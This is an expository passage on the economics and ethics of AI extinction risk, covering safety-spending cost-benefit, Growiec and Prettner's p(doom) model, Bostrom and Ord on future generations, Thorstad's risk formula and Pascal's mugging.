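Smaller programmes are easier to justify. Spending 0.1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $850, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of a 1% risk, or about a twelfth of a 0.1% risk. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, but the first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem could easily achieve more per dollar than Jones assumes.

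None of this gives any weight to people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

The same reasoning can favour taking a risk if the benefits are large enough. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who wants what is best for everyone and must decide whether to let AI take over the economy. Without AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, growth is 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI kills everyone at the start. The planner accepts the gamble if

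(1 − *p*) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The answer depends mainly on a number θ that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It plays the same role as σ in the Ramsey rule. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit, but if θ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling. The results below use a 3% annual discount rate for future welfare.

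| θ | Effect of ever greater wealth | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Welfare grows without limit | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | Each doubling adds the same welfare | 45% |
| 1.5 | Welfare approaches a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Welfare approaches a ceiling faster | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which fits most studies of how people treat financial risk. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% would then be about eighteen times the highest acceptable risk.

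But the 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if an American could live on little more than a dollar a year. At that level, people would already have over 99% of the welfare that wealth can bring, so they would have almost nothing to gain from AI. If today's consumption is 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%, and the typical researcher's 5% would be acceptable.

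The model also leaves out some of the benefits people hope to get from AI. Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from disease. *The AI Dilemma*, an online essay that extends that paper, finds that the case for taking a large risk is weaker if the economy would have grown without advanced AI. Another obvious option, which the essay also suggests, is to delay the AI and use the time to make it safer.

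Growiec and Prettner's planner would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything that happens after that date counts for less than 0.3% of the total value of the future. Many philosophers accept that a distant benefit may be less certain, but object to the idea that someone's suffering or happiness matters less because it happens later.

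### The value of future generations

If future lives are not discounted, the stakes are enormous. In 2013 Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. His calculation quantifies Parfit's reason for thinking that the loss of the last survivors matters most.

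Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* and adds reasons that do not depend on counting future people. For example, extinction would waste what earlier generations built and passed on. If there is no other intelligent life, it would also leave the universe with nobody who could understand it or act morally.

Some people reject the starting point because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. Shulman and Thornley have a more practical concern. If the future is worth 10^16 lives, the argument implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk, and no democratic government could adopt that as a policy.

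### Thorstad's formula

In his reply, David Thorstad accepts that future people count in full. His argument applies to people who think the risk of extinction is high and will stay high. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but later centuries stay as dangerous as before.

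Value of the future before: V = (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Value after the reduction: V′ = (1 − *r* + *fr*)(*v* + V) = (1 − *r* + *fr*) × *v*/*r*

Gain: V′ − V = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out. At Ord's 1 in 6 per century, reducing the risk by a tenth saves the future in one case out of 60, but that future is worth only six centuries on average. At 1 in 100, it saves the future in one case out of 1,000, and the future is worth a hundred centuries. The gain in both cases is a tenth of a century's value. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century's value.

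A tenth of a century of human life is still worth a great deal, roughly what the argument from present lives would suggest. But its value is far below Bostrom's figure, and believing that the danger is greater does not increase that value.

Defenders of the argument from future generations reject the assumption that the risk will last. If the risk falls to *s* per century after this one, the gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*s*. Suppose *r* is again 1 in 6, *f* is a tenth, and *s* is 1 in 10,000, which is about as low as natural risk might be. The gain is then 167 centuries' worth of value. If the later risk is 1 in 100 instead, the gain is 1.7 centuries' worth. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for another twenty centuries before falling to 1 in 10,000, the gain is about 4 centuries' worth. The value is therefore astronomical only if the risk falls very far and fairly soon.

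Ord expects something like this, because he thinks humanity will either learn to control its new powers or not last long. Jones describes work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that gives a possible reason. A society may become powerful enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to spend much on safety, and then become safer as it gets richer. A well-aligned superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers. Thorstad doubts that any such explanation justifies confidence in such a large fall in risk. New technologies have so far added to man-made risks, and there is no record of a civilisation passing through a dangerous period to a safe one.

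Thorstad's simplest formula also assumes that all centuries are equally valuable. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, the gain is *fv*/*r*, which is six times *fv* when the risk is 1 in 6. This gain falls as the risk rises, so pessimism about later centuries still weakens the argument.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Multiplying a probability by the size of a loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use secret powers to guarantee all of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. If there is a one in 10^15 chance that the stranger will do this, the expected benefit is ten lives, so handing over the money looks better than giving to any ordinary charity. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Almost everyone thinks the stranger should get nothing, but it is hard to say which step of the reasoning is wrong.

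A 1% or 0.1% risk of extinction is not tiny in this sense. People fasten their seat belts even for a short drive, when the chance of dying is well below one in a million. The objection applies better to one person's efforts to reduce the risk, which might change the probability of extinction by one part in a trillion. At that scale, people often cannot know whether an action helps at all. A discovery that makes AI slightly easier to control might also lead a company to release a dangerous model sooner. The doubts about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities are also far more serious for one in a trillion than for one in a hundred.

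Ignoring every tiny probability does not work either. If a million people could together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in 100 million on average. If they all ignored contributions that small, nobody would act, even though together they could prevent 83 million expected deaths.

Vast possible gains can also be an argument for recklessness. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with θ at 0.7 would build AI that had a 99.9% chance of killing everyone, because the remaining 0.1% chance offers unlimited welfare. People who find that gamble outrageous should be equally wary of multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff to justify giving up almost everything for a minute reduction in the risk of extinction.
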